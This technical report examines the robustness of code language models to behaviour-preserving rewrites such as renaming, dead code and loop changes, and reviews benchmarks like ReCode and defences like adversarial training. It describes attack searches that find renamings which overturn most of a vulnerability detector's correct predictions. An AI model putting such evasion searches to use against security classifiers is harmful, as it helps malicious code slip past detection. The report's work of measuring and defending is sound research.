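# Robustness of Large Code Language Models to Behaviour-Preserving Rewrites, With and Without Robust Training

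## Rewrites that keep a program's behaviour, and how robustness to them is scored

A behaviour-preserving rewrite, or rewrite for short, changes a program's source code without changing what the program does. For example, a programmer may rename a variable, swap the two branches of an `if` and negate its condition, or turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Language models read source code as text, which a rewrite alters, so a model that completes or repairs a program correctly may fail on the rewritten version. Studies of the robustness of code models measure how often this happens and how far training can prevent it.

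The two kinds of model that matter here are encoder models and code generators. An encoder model, such as CodeBERT, turns a piece of code into a list of numbers that represents it. Developers usually fine-tune an encoder model (train it further on labelled examples) to classify or search code, for instance to flag vulnerable functions or detect "clones", which are pairs of functions that do the same job. A code generator writes code one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. In program synthesis it starts from a natural-language description, and in code completion it starts from a partly written program.

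The weakness first drew attention in small models that classify or summarise code, where it can be severe. According to *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), CodeBERT lost 74.27 points of F1, a score that combines missed clones and false alarms, when redundant code was present in one dataset, but only 0.12 points under reordering. Researchers defended such models with adversarial training, which trains a model on the altered examples that harm it most, and with certificates, which are proved bounds on how far a stated set of changes can move a model's output. Judging whether these defences also work for large code generators requires care about what counts as a rewrite and how to score a model's response to one.

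### One function under four changes

Take a short Python function that returns the position of the first negative number in a list, or -1 if there is none:

```python
def first_negative(values):
    for i in range(len(values)):
        if values[i] < 0:
            return i
    return -1
```

Each of the following versions does the same thing.

```python
# Renaming: i becomes pos
def first_negative(values):
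    for pos in range(len(values)):
        if values[pos] < 0:
            return pos
    return -1

# Structural rewrite: for becomes while
def first_negative(values):
    i = 0
    while i < len(values):
        if values[i] < 0:
            return i
        i += 1
    return -1

# Dead code: a block that never runs
def first_negative(values):
    if False:
        return 0
    for i in range(len(values)):
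        if values[i] < 0:
            return i
    return -1

# Format: a blank line and a split line
def first_negative(values):

    for i \
            in range(len(values)):
        if values[i] < 0:
            return i
    return -1
```

A classifier is robust to these changes if it gives the same answer every time, but a code generator may need to change its output. Suppose the prompt stops after the line that tests for a negative number. The next line should be `return i` in the original and `return pos` in the renamed version, so a model that wrote `return i` in both cases would crash the second program. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines robustness for generators as producing a continuation that is coherent with the altered prompt, whether or not it matches the original continuation.

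Most studies rename variables. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 different rewrites from 28 publications, and 25 of those publications renamed variables. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, had a language model invent new rewrites, some as elaborate as passing a program's state through a circular buffer, and then searched for damaging combinations. On a scale where 0 means "clone" and 1 means "not a clone", a fine-tuned CodeBERT placed the resulting programs at an average distance of 0.947 from their originals, compared with 0.243 for rewrites from earlier work. A robustness score therefore depends on the rewrites as well as the model, and milder rewrites will make a model look more robust.

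### Checking that the behaviour stayed the same

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a rewrite as behaviour-preserving if, on every possible input, the old and new programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same externally observable effects, and either both halt or both fail to halt. Hooda and colleagues note that program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every pair of programs, so researchers use two partial checks.

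One of them works on the syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser extracts from source code. Each rule states the pattern that a rewrite applies to and the conditions under which it is safe. These conditions are easy to get slightly wrong. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is harmless for numbers but can change the result for strings, so Mahmud and colleagues swap operands only where a tool can infer safe types for both. They never rename a function's parameters, because renaming `values` in the example above would break any caller that wrote `first_negative(values=...)`. Adding dead code needs conditions too, because a Python program can inspect its own variables and classes, and an assignment anywhere in a function makes that name local to the whole function. For example, a dead `limit = 0` would break a function that reads a global variable called `limit`. The team skips any site where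 they cannot establish a condition from the code.

The other check runs tests before and after the rewrite and compares the outcomes. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 rewrites separately to every eligible site in three large Python projects and ran the projects' own suites, 42,971 tests in all. Every test kept its outcome. They describe this evidence as limited by what the tests cover and "not a proof of equivalence". A suite that always passes arguments by position would miss the renamed parameter, and a suite that exercises only normal runs would miss a change in error handling. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) includes a rewrite that makes such a change, leaving normal executions alone but, by its own account, altering error handling.

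Published rewrites often fail these standards. Hort and colleagues took 39 rewrites from four public code collections, applied them to C and C++ functions, and read up to 20 results for each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did. One rewrite moved the definition of a loop variable into the first of two loops, so the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. Such faults matter for robustness research because a model's failure on a broken program is not evidence that the model lacks robustness.

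### The ReCode benchmark

Much of the work on code generators relies on one benchmark, *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022). It builds on two standard sets of Python problems, HumanEval with 164 problems and MBPP with 974. Each problem has a function signature, a docstring (the text that documents a Python function), a reference solution and tests that decide whether a generated function is correct. *ReCode* perturbs the prompts with what the paper reports as over 30 transformations, though its tables list 28, in four classes.

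| Class | Transformations | Examples | What the prompt contains | Perturbed prompts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | typos, synonyms, translation into German and back | signature and docstring | up to 38 |
| Function name | 6 | `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`, typos | signature and docstring | up to 26 |
| Syntax | 6 | dead code, swapped operands, `for` to `while`, three kinds of renaming | the same, plus half the reference solution | up to 26 |
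| Format | 6 | tabs for spaces, split lines, blank lines, docstring to comments | the same, plus half the reference solution | up to 10 |

The syntax and format classes alter existing code, so Wang and colleagues supply the first half of the reference solution, rounded down to whole lines, and the model completes the rest. This is easier than writing the whole solution, so these two classes have a separate baseline, which is the model's success on the half-finished solutions before any perturbation.

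Only part of the benchmark consists of strict rewrites. A typo in a docstring doesn't change the program's behaviour, because Python does not execute docstrings, but it does change the request given to the model, and no test suite can establish that the request still means the same thing. Wang and colleagues protected variable, function and type names from the text perturbations and kept typo rates low (a 5% chance per character in the keyboard-typo transformation). They then used human judgement to check meaning, showing a sample of 150 pairs of original and perturbed prompts to five annotators who knew Python. For 90% of the pairs, a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved. Annotators also rated the perturbed prompts as less natural, at 0.75 for HumanEval and 0.80 for MBPP, against 0.92 for the originals.

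The syntax class may also contain faulty rewrites. Wang and colleagues took dead-code insertion, operand swapping and loop conversion from an earlier project called NatGen, and none of the 16 rewrites that passed the manual check by Hort and colleagues came from NatGen. That check covered C and C++, while ReCode uses Python, so it does not show that ReCode's rewrites are faulty, but two of the printed examples raise concerns. One converts a loop that shortens a string as it runs. The `for` version fixes the number of steps at the start, whereas the `while` version checks the string's length at each step, and the two agree only because a `break` ends the loop right after the first deletion. The other example shows the dead-code transformation, which fills its dummy blocks with statements copied from nearby and here puts a `break` ahead of the loop it came from. Older versions of Python ignored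 such a line if it could never run, but current versions cannot compile the function, so no continuation could pass the tests.

### Pass@1, robust pass@1 and robust drop

The ordinary measure of a code generator is pass@1, the probability that one generated program passes all the tests. To estimate it, an evaluator generates n programs for a problem, counts the number c that pass, and averages over problems:

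pass@1 = average over problems of c / n

This is the simplest case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes. The general formula is the average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Robust pass@1 replaces c with a stricter count. The evaluator makes s perturbed variants of each prompt and generates n programs for every variant. Sample number i counts as a success only if the i-th program is correct for all s variants. Writing r for the number of such successes,

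robust pass@1 = average over problems of r / n

robust drop = (pass@1 − robust pass@1) / pass@1

If a model solves 50 of 100 problems as given and solves 30 under every variant, its robust drop is 40%. The drop can be negative because the original prompt is not one of the variants. The "worst case" is the worst of several random draws. Wang and colleagues did not search for the variant most likely to defeat a given model, which would take more computing and tend to produce unnatural prompts. Such a search could only lower the score.

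In the main ReCode tests, s is 5, and the score for a class also takes the worst case over every transformation in the class. Each deterministic transformation contributes one variant and each random one contributes five, which gives the counts in the table. A model must therefore succeed up to 38 times to count as robust on one docstring problem, but only ten times on a format problem. Some of the difference in scores between classes must come from these unequal counts, whatever the model's real sensitivities are.

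Worst-case scores also do not count cases where a rewrite helps the model. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) describes a faulty Java program that a repair model, RepairLlama, could fix only after a rewrite had moved a complicated condition into a separate variable. To count changes in both directions, Wang and colleagues report a third figure, robust relative. With a single output per prompt, it is the share of problems that the model either solves originally but fails on at least one variant, or fails originally but solves on at least one variant. A high value indicates instability but does not show whether the rewrites did more harm than good.

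### Sampling noise in worst-case scores

Randomness in the model's output causes a more serious problem. Code generators often sample each token according to its predicted probability, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one run and a wrong one on the next. A model that passes a certain problem with probability 0.9, however the problem is worded or formatted, has zero sensitivity to rewrites. Given ten variants and independent draws, it passes all ten with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. Its pass@1 is 0.9, so the formula gives a robust drop of 61%.

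A model with a constant success probability p shows an apparent drop of 1 − p^(s − 1), which depends heavily on p.

| Success probability on every prompt | Apparent drop, 5 variants | Apparent drop, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.8% |

Generating more samples per variant does not help, because it gives a more precise estimate of p to the power s, which is the wrong quantity. Two models that are equally insensitive to rewrites and have the same pass@1 can also get very different scores. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a drop of zero, while one that solves every problem half the time has a drop of nearly 100% over ten variants. A training method could therefore improve the score by making a model more consistent from run to run, without changing how it responds to rewrites. Perturbations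 that accidentally change a problem's meaning also compound across variants. If one variant in ten were unfair, independently of the others, only 59% of problems would have all five variants fair.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same program, and any difference between the original and a variant must come from the edit. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, so randomness affects only a side experiment that sampled at a low temperature (a setting that keeps the randomness small). The drop still grows with s under greedy decoding, but legitimately, because more variants give more chances to find an edit that really changes the outcome. Greedy decoding cannot show how close the choice between tokens was. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a blank line may be enough to change which one is chosen, and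 the score treats the resulting failure the same as one where the wrong token was by far the more probable.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated their robust training on the same benchmark, with five samples per problem and ten variants. Their robust drops must therefore include some sampling noise, both for models that received the training and for those that did not, and readers cannot subtract this noise using the published averages.

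Evaluators can instead keep the randomness and measure it by running the model many times on both the original and rewritten versions, then comparing the two success rates. The imaginary model scores 0.9 on both, so the difference is correctly zero. Mahmud and colleagues adopted this paired design for coding agents because their runs vary too much for a single comparison to be reliable. A worst-case score could have a similar control, in which the unchanged prompt is run ten times and scored by the same all-or-nothing rule as the ten variants.

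An average score doesn't show whether a model consistently fails on a particular variant or occasionally fails on any of them. A model that always passes nine variants and always fails the tenth has the same average as one that passes each variant nine times in ten. Distinguishing between them requires repeated runs on each variant, which multiplies the compute needed.

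## What the defences for small code models assume, and what changes when the output is code

Adversarial training, the main defence for small models that classify or summarise code, assumes that a rewrite does not change the correct output. For example, a vulnerable function is still vulnerable after someone renames its variables. The method also needs a search that finds harmful rewrites quickly enough to run throughout training. Both requirements are harder to meet when the model generates code, and the search requirement is the more difficult one to fix.

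### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights w (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour) that minimise the average loss. The loss L(w, x, y) grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct output y for the program x. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most harmful version of each program instead. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, define that version with a "k-adversary", an imaginary opponent who may apply any sequence of k rewrites from a fixed list. If q is one such sequence, including details such as the new names, and Q^k is the set of all of them, the objective is

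minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over q in Q^k of L(w, q(x), y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the rewrites that most increase the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. With k = 2, for example, the adversary might rename `i` in the function `first_negative` and then add a dead block. Once the model handles that pair, the adversary searches for another. The formula replaces the program x with q(x) but leaves y unchanged, because the objective assumes that a rewrite never changes the correct output.

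Augmentation leaves out the inner search and adds randomly rewritten programs to the training data. Publications sometimes conflate it with adversarial training. For example, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes "adversarial training through data augmentation" as the main emerging defence against disguised malicious code. The distinction matters because only a search that runs during training can track the model's weaknesses as they change.

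Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the exact maximum is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof builds a program whose variables store the states of several finite automata (simple machines that accept or reject strings), and a transformation that moves every automaton one step on a chosen letter. The loss is 1 when all the automata accept, so maximising it would reveal whether any single string is accepted by all of them. This result has limited bearing on practice, and it does not show that one harmful renaming is hard to find. The proof needs sequences of transformations whose length can grow exponentially with the number of automata, and its transformation changes the values that the program assigns, so it isn't a rewrite in the sense used here.

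The team's practical search first goes through the kinds of rewrite, leaving a hole wherever one needs a name or a string. For example, a rewrite might add a block of dead code that assigns 0 to a variable not yet named. The search then puts a placeholder in the hole and computes the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each word in the vocabulary would raise the loss in that position. One backward pass through the model is enough to rank all 15,000 words, and the search picks the top one.

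Training required several further shortcuts, so the "worst case" that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained against is only an approximation. They prepared the programs with holes in advance and refreshed the chosen words only once every one or two passes through the data. They also chose the worst kind of rewrite for a whole batch of programs, not for each program, and gave unmodified code 40% of the weight in the loss.

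### Training against one rewrite and testing against five

The experiments tested code summarisation, here meaning the prediction of a method's name from its body. One model, seq2seq, reads the code as a sequence of word fragments with an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The other, code2seq, reads a sample of paths through the syntax tree. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained both on four Java and Python datasets, using 150,000 methods from each. Their adversary could choose from eight changes, including dead code, three kinds of renaming, one step of loop unrolling and a `try`/`catch` wrapper. Another inserts a print statement, which changes the program's output and so fails the strict definition of a rewrite, although it would rarely change a method's name.

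The table gives F1 over the words in each method's name, on one of the Java datasets. All the robust training used k = 1.

| Model and training | Unmodified code | Attack with k = 1 | Attack with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| seq2seq, augmentation | 32.6 | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| seq2seq, worst kind of rewrite, random words | 38.1 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq, full search | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
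| code2seq, ordinary | 39.2 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| code2seq, augmentation | 39.4 | 19.7 | 11.8 |
| code2seq, worst kind of rewrite, random words | 40.0 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| code2seq, full search | 40.6 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

Across the four datasets, training against single rewrites raised F1 under the five-rewrite attack by 14.8 to 19.9 points for seq2seq and by 5.0 to 11.9 points for code2seq. This is useful because a search over single rewrites only has to try eight kinds, while there are 8^5 = 32,768 sequences of five. The search was also worthwhile, since augmentation without it helped seq2seq much less and code2seq hardly at all.

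The figures for k = 5 somewhat overstate robustness, because the attack tried only ten random sequences per method. When the team raised this to fifty, the F1 of the best seq2seq model in the table fell from 29.7 to 27.4. Some of the gain also reflects a general improvement in the model. On the CodeSearchNet Python data, full adversarial training added 16.0 points under a single-rewrite attack and 7.3 points on unmodified code. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that code2seq gains less because one rewrite can alter many of the tree paths it takes as input.

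Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, found less benefit from adversarial training on its own. Their models predicted types in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string, and a prediction counted as robust only if a long search found no modification that made it wrong. The same min-max objective raised robustness by only 0.2 to 7 percentage points across five architectures. They attribute the small gains to the models reading the whole program, which means any edit can disturb every prediction.

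They trained a series of models, each of which could abstain when unsure and leave those cases to the next, and removed the connections in each program that mattered little to the prediction. For one graph network, robustness was 67.0% with this method, 57.9% with adversarial training alone and 52.1% with ordinary training. Pruning suits type prediction because a model can predict that `parseInt` returns a number without using its arguments. A code generator can discard less, because a variable that is irrelevant to one token may be the next token it has to write.

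The changes permitted in that study also depend on the task. They include replacing the number 2 with 7, which changes what a program does but not its types. A type predictor should ignore this change, but a code generator that ignored it would often write the wrong program.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of code

Searching over actual names is awkward because there is nothing halfway between `i` and `pos`. A model does not process names directly, however. It first converts each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and embeddings can change by small amounts. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, use this in a method called SPACE. If e(x) stands for the embeddings of program x and δ for a perturbation of limited size ε, their objective is

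minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, e(x) + δ, y) ]

The inner search takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, shrinking δ whenever it exceeds the limit. SPACE adds two constraints suited to code. It does not perturb keywords such as `for` and `return`, and it gives every occurrence of an identifier the same perturbation, so the three uses of `i` in `first_negative` still match.

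Li and colleagues tried this on CodeBERT and on GraphCodeBERT, a similar encoder model also trained on the flow of data between variables. In vulnerability detection, SPACE raised GraphCodeBERT's accuracy from 64.06% to 66.12%. ALERT, the strongest of the three renaming attacks they ran, overturned 65.89% of the model's correct predictions, down from 76.95%. Together, these figures mean that the model classified about 23% of functions correctly both before the attack and under it, up from about 15%. This is a real improvement, but the model is still easy to defeat. Augmentation with rewritten programs lowered the attack's success rate only to 75.91%, and adversarial perturbations of all tokens without the two constraints lowered it only slightly further, to 73.53%.

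The study also included a task with text output, in which a decoder (the part of a model that generates output) answers questions about a function. It scored the answers with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference. Rewriting the code lowered the ordinary GraphCodeBERT model's score by 3.55 BLEU points on Python and 3.10 on Java, and SPACE reduced these drops to 2.12 and 1.25. Even in a text task, a rewrite can change the correct output. Some reference answers mentioned variables by name, so Li and colleagues renamed those variables in the questions and answers as well as in the code.

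This makes the embedding method harder to interpret for a code generator. When SPACE shifts the embedding of `i`, the result is usually not the embedding of any real name, so the completion has no new name to use and the target remains `i`. The model learns to keep writing `i` when its input embedding is slightly shifted. It may or may not also learn to write `pos` when `i` is actually renamed to `pos`, since the objective does not train it to do so.

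### Early experiments with models that write code

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, went further towards generation. They tested GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on two classification tasks, on summarising code in English, and on translating between Java and C#. Their "adversarial training" adds the loss on an altered program to the loss on the original. It has no inner search, so it is augmentation in this report's terms.

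Three of their four alterations are not behaviour-preserving rewrites either. One deletes a random part of the syntax tree, and two list the program's tokens in the order a traversal of the tree visits them, which normally produces code that won't compile. The fourth replaces the function's name with a random word. This preserves behaviour if every caller is updated to match, and only its results bear directly on rewrites. The next table shows how often a translation matched the reference exactly, averaged over the two translation directions.

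| Model | Original code | Function name replaced | Name replaced, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 59.10% | 57.50% | 60.50% |
| PLBART | 64.80% | 34.15% | 63.75% |
| CodeT5 | 66.45% | 61.80% | 66.2% |
| UniXcoder | 63.45% | 60.75% | 63.35% |

The same replacement changed clone-detection F1 by less than one point for every model, so translation was more sensitive to the name than classification was. Training appears to have reversed nearly all of the damage.

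One problem with this reading is that the paper's objective keeps the target y unchanged when it alters x. Suppose a function called `max` is renamed `sum`. A faithful translation of the new program defines `sum`, but the unchanged reference still defines `max`. If the references did keep their old names, exact match would mark the faithful translation wrong, and training would reward the model for working out the old name from the body. Part of the fall in PLBART's score could then come from correct translations, and part of the recovery could come from the model learning to restore old names, which would be a new fault. The problem mostly doesn't arise for English summaries, because a function that returns the larger of two numbers does so under any name. Renaming the function lowered CodeT5's summary score by 4.71 BLEU points, and training recovered 3.16 of them.

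### When the completion has to follow the prompt

Zhang and colleagues define the distinction formally in *CodeFort*. Let p be a prompt, c the reference completion and T a single change, such as renaming `i` to `b`. A perturbation is a family of such changes. Correct(...) means that the finished function passes all the tests, and + joins two pieces of text.

- A perturbation is context-free if, for every T in it, Correct(T(p) + c).
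- It is context-sensitive if, for every T in it, Correct(T(p) + T(c)) but not Correct(T(p) + c).

Replacing a word in a docstring with a synonym is a context-free perturbation, since the old completion still works. The paper's example of a context-sensitive perturbation uses a function that finds the largest divisor of n smaller than n, with the prompt ending after the `for` line.

```python
# Original
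def largest_divisor(n):
    for i in reversed(range(n)):
        # the completion starts here
        if n % i == 0:
            return i

# After renaming i to b
def largest_divisor(n):
    for b in reversed(range(n)):
        # the completion starts here
        if n % b == 0:
            return b
```

The old completion would crash if it followed the new prompt, just as `return i` would in the renamed `first_negative`. A model f is robust to the perturbation if Correct(T(p) + f(T(p))) holds for every T. This condition covers both categories.

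Which category a change belongs to, if any, depends on where the prompt stops as well as on the type of change. Renaming a variable that the rest of the function never uses leaves the old completion correct. A family of renamings that includes both such a variable and one that is used later satisfies neither definition. Renaming the function itself is usually context-free, but not if the solution is recursive, because it then has to call itself by name.

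When a rewrite changes the structure of the code, the correct completion may need an extra line, not just a substitution. Suppose a prompt contains `first_negative` up to the line that tests for a negative number. In the `for` version, the model can finish with `return i` and `return -1`. In the `while` version, it must also write `i += 1` between them, or the loop will run forever whenever the first number is not negative.

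*Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (2023) uses the mathematical terms invariance and equivariance for these two kinds of requirement on code models. A function f is invariant if a change T to its input p leaves its output the same, f(T(p)) = f(p), and equivariant if the output changes in the same way, f(T(p)) = T(f(p)). A vulnerability detector should be invariant under renaming. If a generator is equivariant under renaming and correct on the original prompt, it will also be correct on the renamed one. Zhang and colleagues require less than equivariance, since a generator may answer the renamed prompt with a quite different program that also works.

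Training can accommodate this difference fairly easily. A developer can rewrite the complete program before dividing it into prompt and completion, so that the two always agree. The loss inside the min-max objective then becomes L(w, T(p), T(c)), with the rewritten completion T(c) replacing the fixed label. However, generators usually learn by predicting every token of a program, including those that a perturbation has inserted, so they may begin to write the dead code and typos that a classifier would only read. *CodeFort* includes a way to leave such tokens out of the loss.

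### Comparing outputs of different lengths

Some defences penalise a model directly for responding differently to an original input and its altered version. With a classifier this means comparing two lists of probabilities, one for each version. A generator produces such a list for every token, and the two versions of a program often have different numbers of tokens. Suppose that `i` in the divisor function becomes `candidate`, which the model splits into two tokens:

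| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before renaming | `if` | `n` | `%` | `i` | `==` | `0` | `:` | `return` | `i` | | |
| After renaming | `if` | `n` | `%` | `cand` | `idate` | `==` | `0` | `:` | `return` | `cand` | `idate` |

Matching by position would push the model to predict the same thing at position 6, where one version has `0` and the other has `==`. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by matching only the tokens that the perturbation left unchanged, which here means everything except the variable's name. The renamed tokens, where the output has to change, therefore get no direct signal.

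A deeper problem is that a task can have many correct programs. In the divisor example, `if not n % b` works as well as `if n % b == 0`, and so does a completion that builds a list of all divisors and returns the largest. The usual training loss rewards only the reference solution. If a renaming makes the model switch from one correct solution to another, the loss rises even though the output is still correct. Scores based on overlap with a reference have the same defect, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU may underestimate the correctness of generated code.

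### The cost of the inner search

An objective that matches the definition of robustness would use tests:

minimise over w: average over p of [ max over T of the probability that the model's completion of T(p) fails the tests ]

The inner maximum is hard to compute because there are many candidates and each one takes time to try. A function with ten names and 100 possible replacements for each has 100^10 = 10^20 combinations. Trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. A classifier has just as many candidates, but it can score each one in a single pass, and gradients indicate which to try first. A generator has to write a whole completion one token at a time before the tests can run, and a pass-or-fail result has no useful gradient.

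A search for the most harmful rewrite can stop at the first failure without trying every candidate, because under greedy decoding a completion either passes or fails and no result is worse than a failure. *XOXO* (2025), which studies harmful renamings in the code that accompanies a request, needed on average between 20 and 501 model queries per problem on two Python benchmarks, depending on the model. That is practical for an evaluation with a few hundred problems. For a training set of 150,000 programs, the size that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, one pass through the data would take roughly 3 to 75 million queries, and each update to the weights would make the rewrites found earlier less relevant. Even with a small code2seq model and a gradient-based search, Ramakrishnan and colleagues needed about three hours to prepare and score ten variants of each of 20,000 test methods.

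*XOXO* also reports that attacks still succeeded more than 87% of the time against every model tested after adversarial examples were added to the training sets. This is evidence against adding known failures to a dataset as a defence, but it is weaker evidence about the full min-max procedure, which keeps searching for adversarial examples as the model changes.

Searching for the renaming that most increases the loss on the renamed reference takes less compute, because one pass scores each candidate and gradients can guide the search again. But this search can favour long or strange names, which are hard to predict when they first appear and take more tokens to write. These names raise the loss even if the model handles the program's logic correctly, so training would focus on odd spellings. Limiting the candidates to plausible names and leaving the first appearance out of the loss should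 reduce the problem, though training would still favour one reference solution.

The search also magnifies mistakes in the rewrites, because it selects whatever raises the loss, and a change that breaks the program is likely to do so. Random augmentation selects a faulty rewrite only by chance. Hort and colleagues found many faulty rewrites in published collections, so this is a practical concern. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls for "provably correct code transformation engines" for adversarial training. These matter more for a generator than for a classifier, because a generator also learns to write the rewritten code.

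### What theory alone cannot settle

Adversarial training might still work on a large code generator, but these arguments show that its usual objective needs a different target and that an exact inner search is infeasible. The search was inexact for small models too, and they still improved.

There is also no theorem that explains why training with k = 1 helped against k = 5. It may have worked because the eight rewrites mostly disrupt a model's predictions in similar ways, by adding irrelevant words, so that learning to ignore one kind helps with the others. In generation, a renaming and a change of loop place separate demands on the completion, and training on each may not prepare a model for both at once. But a large generator's pretraining data contains the same algorithms under many different names, so the model might need only a little random augmentation, and a compute-intensive search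 might add nothing. Theory also does not predict how robust training affects ordinary performance. All five of Bielik and Vechev's models became slightly less accurate on unmodified code after adversarial training, while SPACE improved both accuracy and robustness.

To decide between these possibilities, an experiment would have to train separate copies of one generator on original programs, randomly rewritten programs, and rewrites selected by a search, with the same amount of compute for each. The tests would have to include rewrites absent from all the training data, because a model can learn to handle the rewrites it was trained on without becoming less sensitive to others.

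## Benchmark tests of models that had no robust training

How much a defence can achieve depends on how much performance models lose without one. Wang and colleagues made early measurements of this loss in code generators by running ReCode on nine models from the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families. These models date from 2021 and 2022, have 1 to 16 billion parameters, and are weak by current standards. The best, CodeGen-16B-mono, solved 30.5% of HumanEval problems from the description alone. The results are mostly of historical interest, although later studies copied the method.

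| Class of change | Average robust drop, HumanEval | Average robust drop, MBPP | CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, ordinary and robust pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 60.7% | 75.3% | 30.5%, 12.8% |
| Function name | 41.6% | 46.6% | 30.5%, 21.3% |
| Syntax | 72.6% | 93.4% | 54.9%, 15.9% |
| Format | 43.3% | 45.7% | 54.9%, 35.4% |

Syntax changes reduced performance the most on both sets of problems. The number of variants does not explain this, because a model had to pass up to 38 docstring variants but only up to 26 syntax variants. Wang and colleagues infer that the models have a limited understanding of syntax.

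A worst-case score can't establish that on its own, because a model fails the whole problem if it fails any one of the six syntax transformations. Some failures may also come from dead-code rewrites that cannot compile, which even a perfect model would fail. On MBPP, none of the nine models passed every syntax variant for more than 3.8% of problems, which is low enough to raise doubts about the variants as well as the models.

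Some alterations also turned failures into successes. CodeGen-16B-mono completed 57.1% of the unaltered MBPP programs, and its robust relative score for syntax was 67.0%. Together with the 3.8% above, these figures imply that it failed between 10% and 14% of problems as given but solved them in at least one altered form.

### Java, C++ and JavaScript

*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) adapts ReCode's changes to HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. It also translates a stricter set of tests, which raises the average number of tests per problem from about seven to more than 700. Two of the six models it tests, Magicoder 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, are much stronger than the models in the original ReCode tests.

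The team used each transformation to make five versions of each prompt. They scored models on whether they passed all five and, separately, on whether they passed at least three. The table shows robust drops averaged over Java, C++ and JavaScript.

| Class of change | Magicoder, all five | Magicoder, three of five | Qwen2.5-Coder, all five | Qwen2.5-Coder, three of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 35% | 9% | 43% | 11% |
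| Syntax | 30% | 20% | 37% | 19% |
| Format | 12% | 1% | 16% | −2% |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that changes to the description are at least as disruptive as changes to syntax, which is true when a model must pass all five versions. Under the milder rule, syntax changes are more disruptive. A likely reason is that random typos and synonyms differ between the five versions, so a model often fails on only one of them. Some syntax changes, such as renaming the most frequent variable to `VAR_0`, produce the same prompt every time, so a model that fails once will probably fail again.

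Sampling noise may also widen the gap between the two scores. The paper describes its decoding as greedy, but it also lists a temperature of 0.2 and notes that identical prompts could produce different programs. The format drop nearly disappears under the milder rule, which suggests that these two models have little consistent trouble with blank lines and indentation.

The largest drops in the study, about 90% under both docstring and function-name changes, come from InCoder-1B on Java. However, that model solved only about three of the 164 problems (2%) before the changes. The comparison between languages is also less clear than the paper suggests. Rabbi and colleagues call Java the most robust language and C++ the most fragile, yet Magicoder's drops were no larger in C++ than in Java for three of the four classes of change.

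Having Magicoder repair the altered docstrings before it wrote code helped slightly with simple errors but sometimes made results worse when the wording had changed.

### Edits that remove information or change the task

A function's name has no effect on what the function computes, but in a prompt it can indicate what the model should write. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) replaced the function names in 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, with the uninformative word `solved`. They graded every program on the tests for the original problem, and pass rates fell by 10 to 21 percentage points. The problem descriptions had already undergone other edits, in up to ten cumulative steps, which weakens the result as evidence of sensitivity to renaming.

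| Edit to the description | Pass rate, name kept | Pass rate, name masked | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | about 85% | 65% | The model recovered the original task from what remained |
| Replacing ordinary words with obscure terms | 56% | 46% | The model wrote the usual solution despite the new term |
| Reversing a key word, such as "max" to "min" | 46% | 34% | The model probably ignored the new instruction |

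Only the first row resembles a loss of ability, and masking the name there removed information that a human programmer would also have needed, since the name may have been the clearest remaining statement of the task. In the last row, a model that correctly returned the minimum would fail tests written for the maximum, so a lower pass rate can mean that the model followed the prompt more closely. Ismailov and Asanova make this point, and they treat many of the passes as a fault.

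The share of words deleted is also uncertain. According to the paper, the shortest prompts are missing 90% of their words, but its stated procedure of deleting 10% of the remaining words ten times would remove only about 65%.

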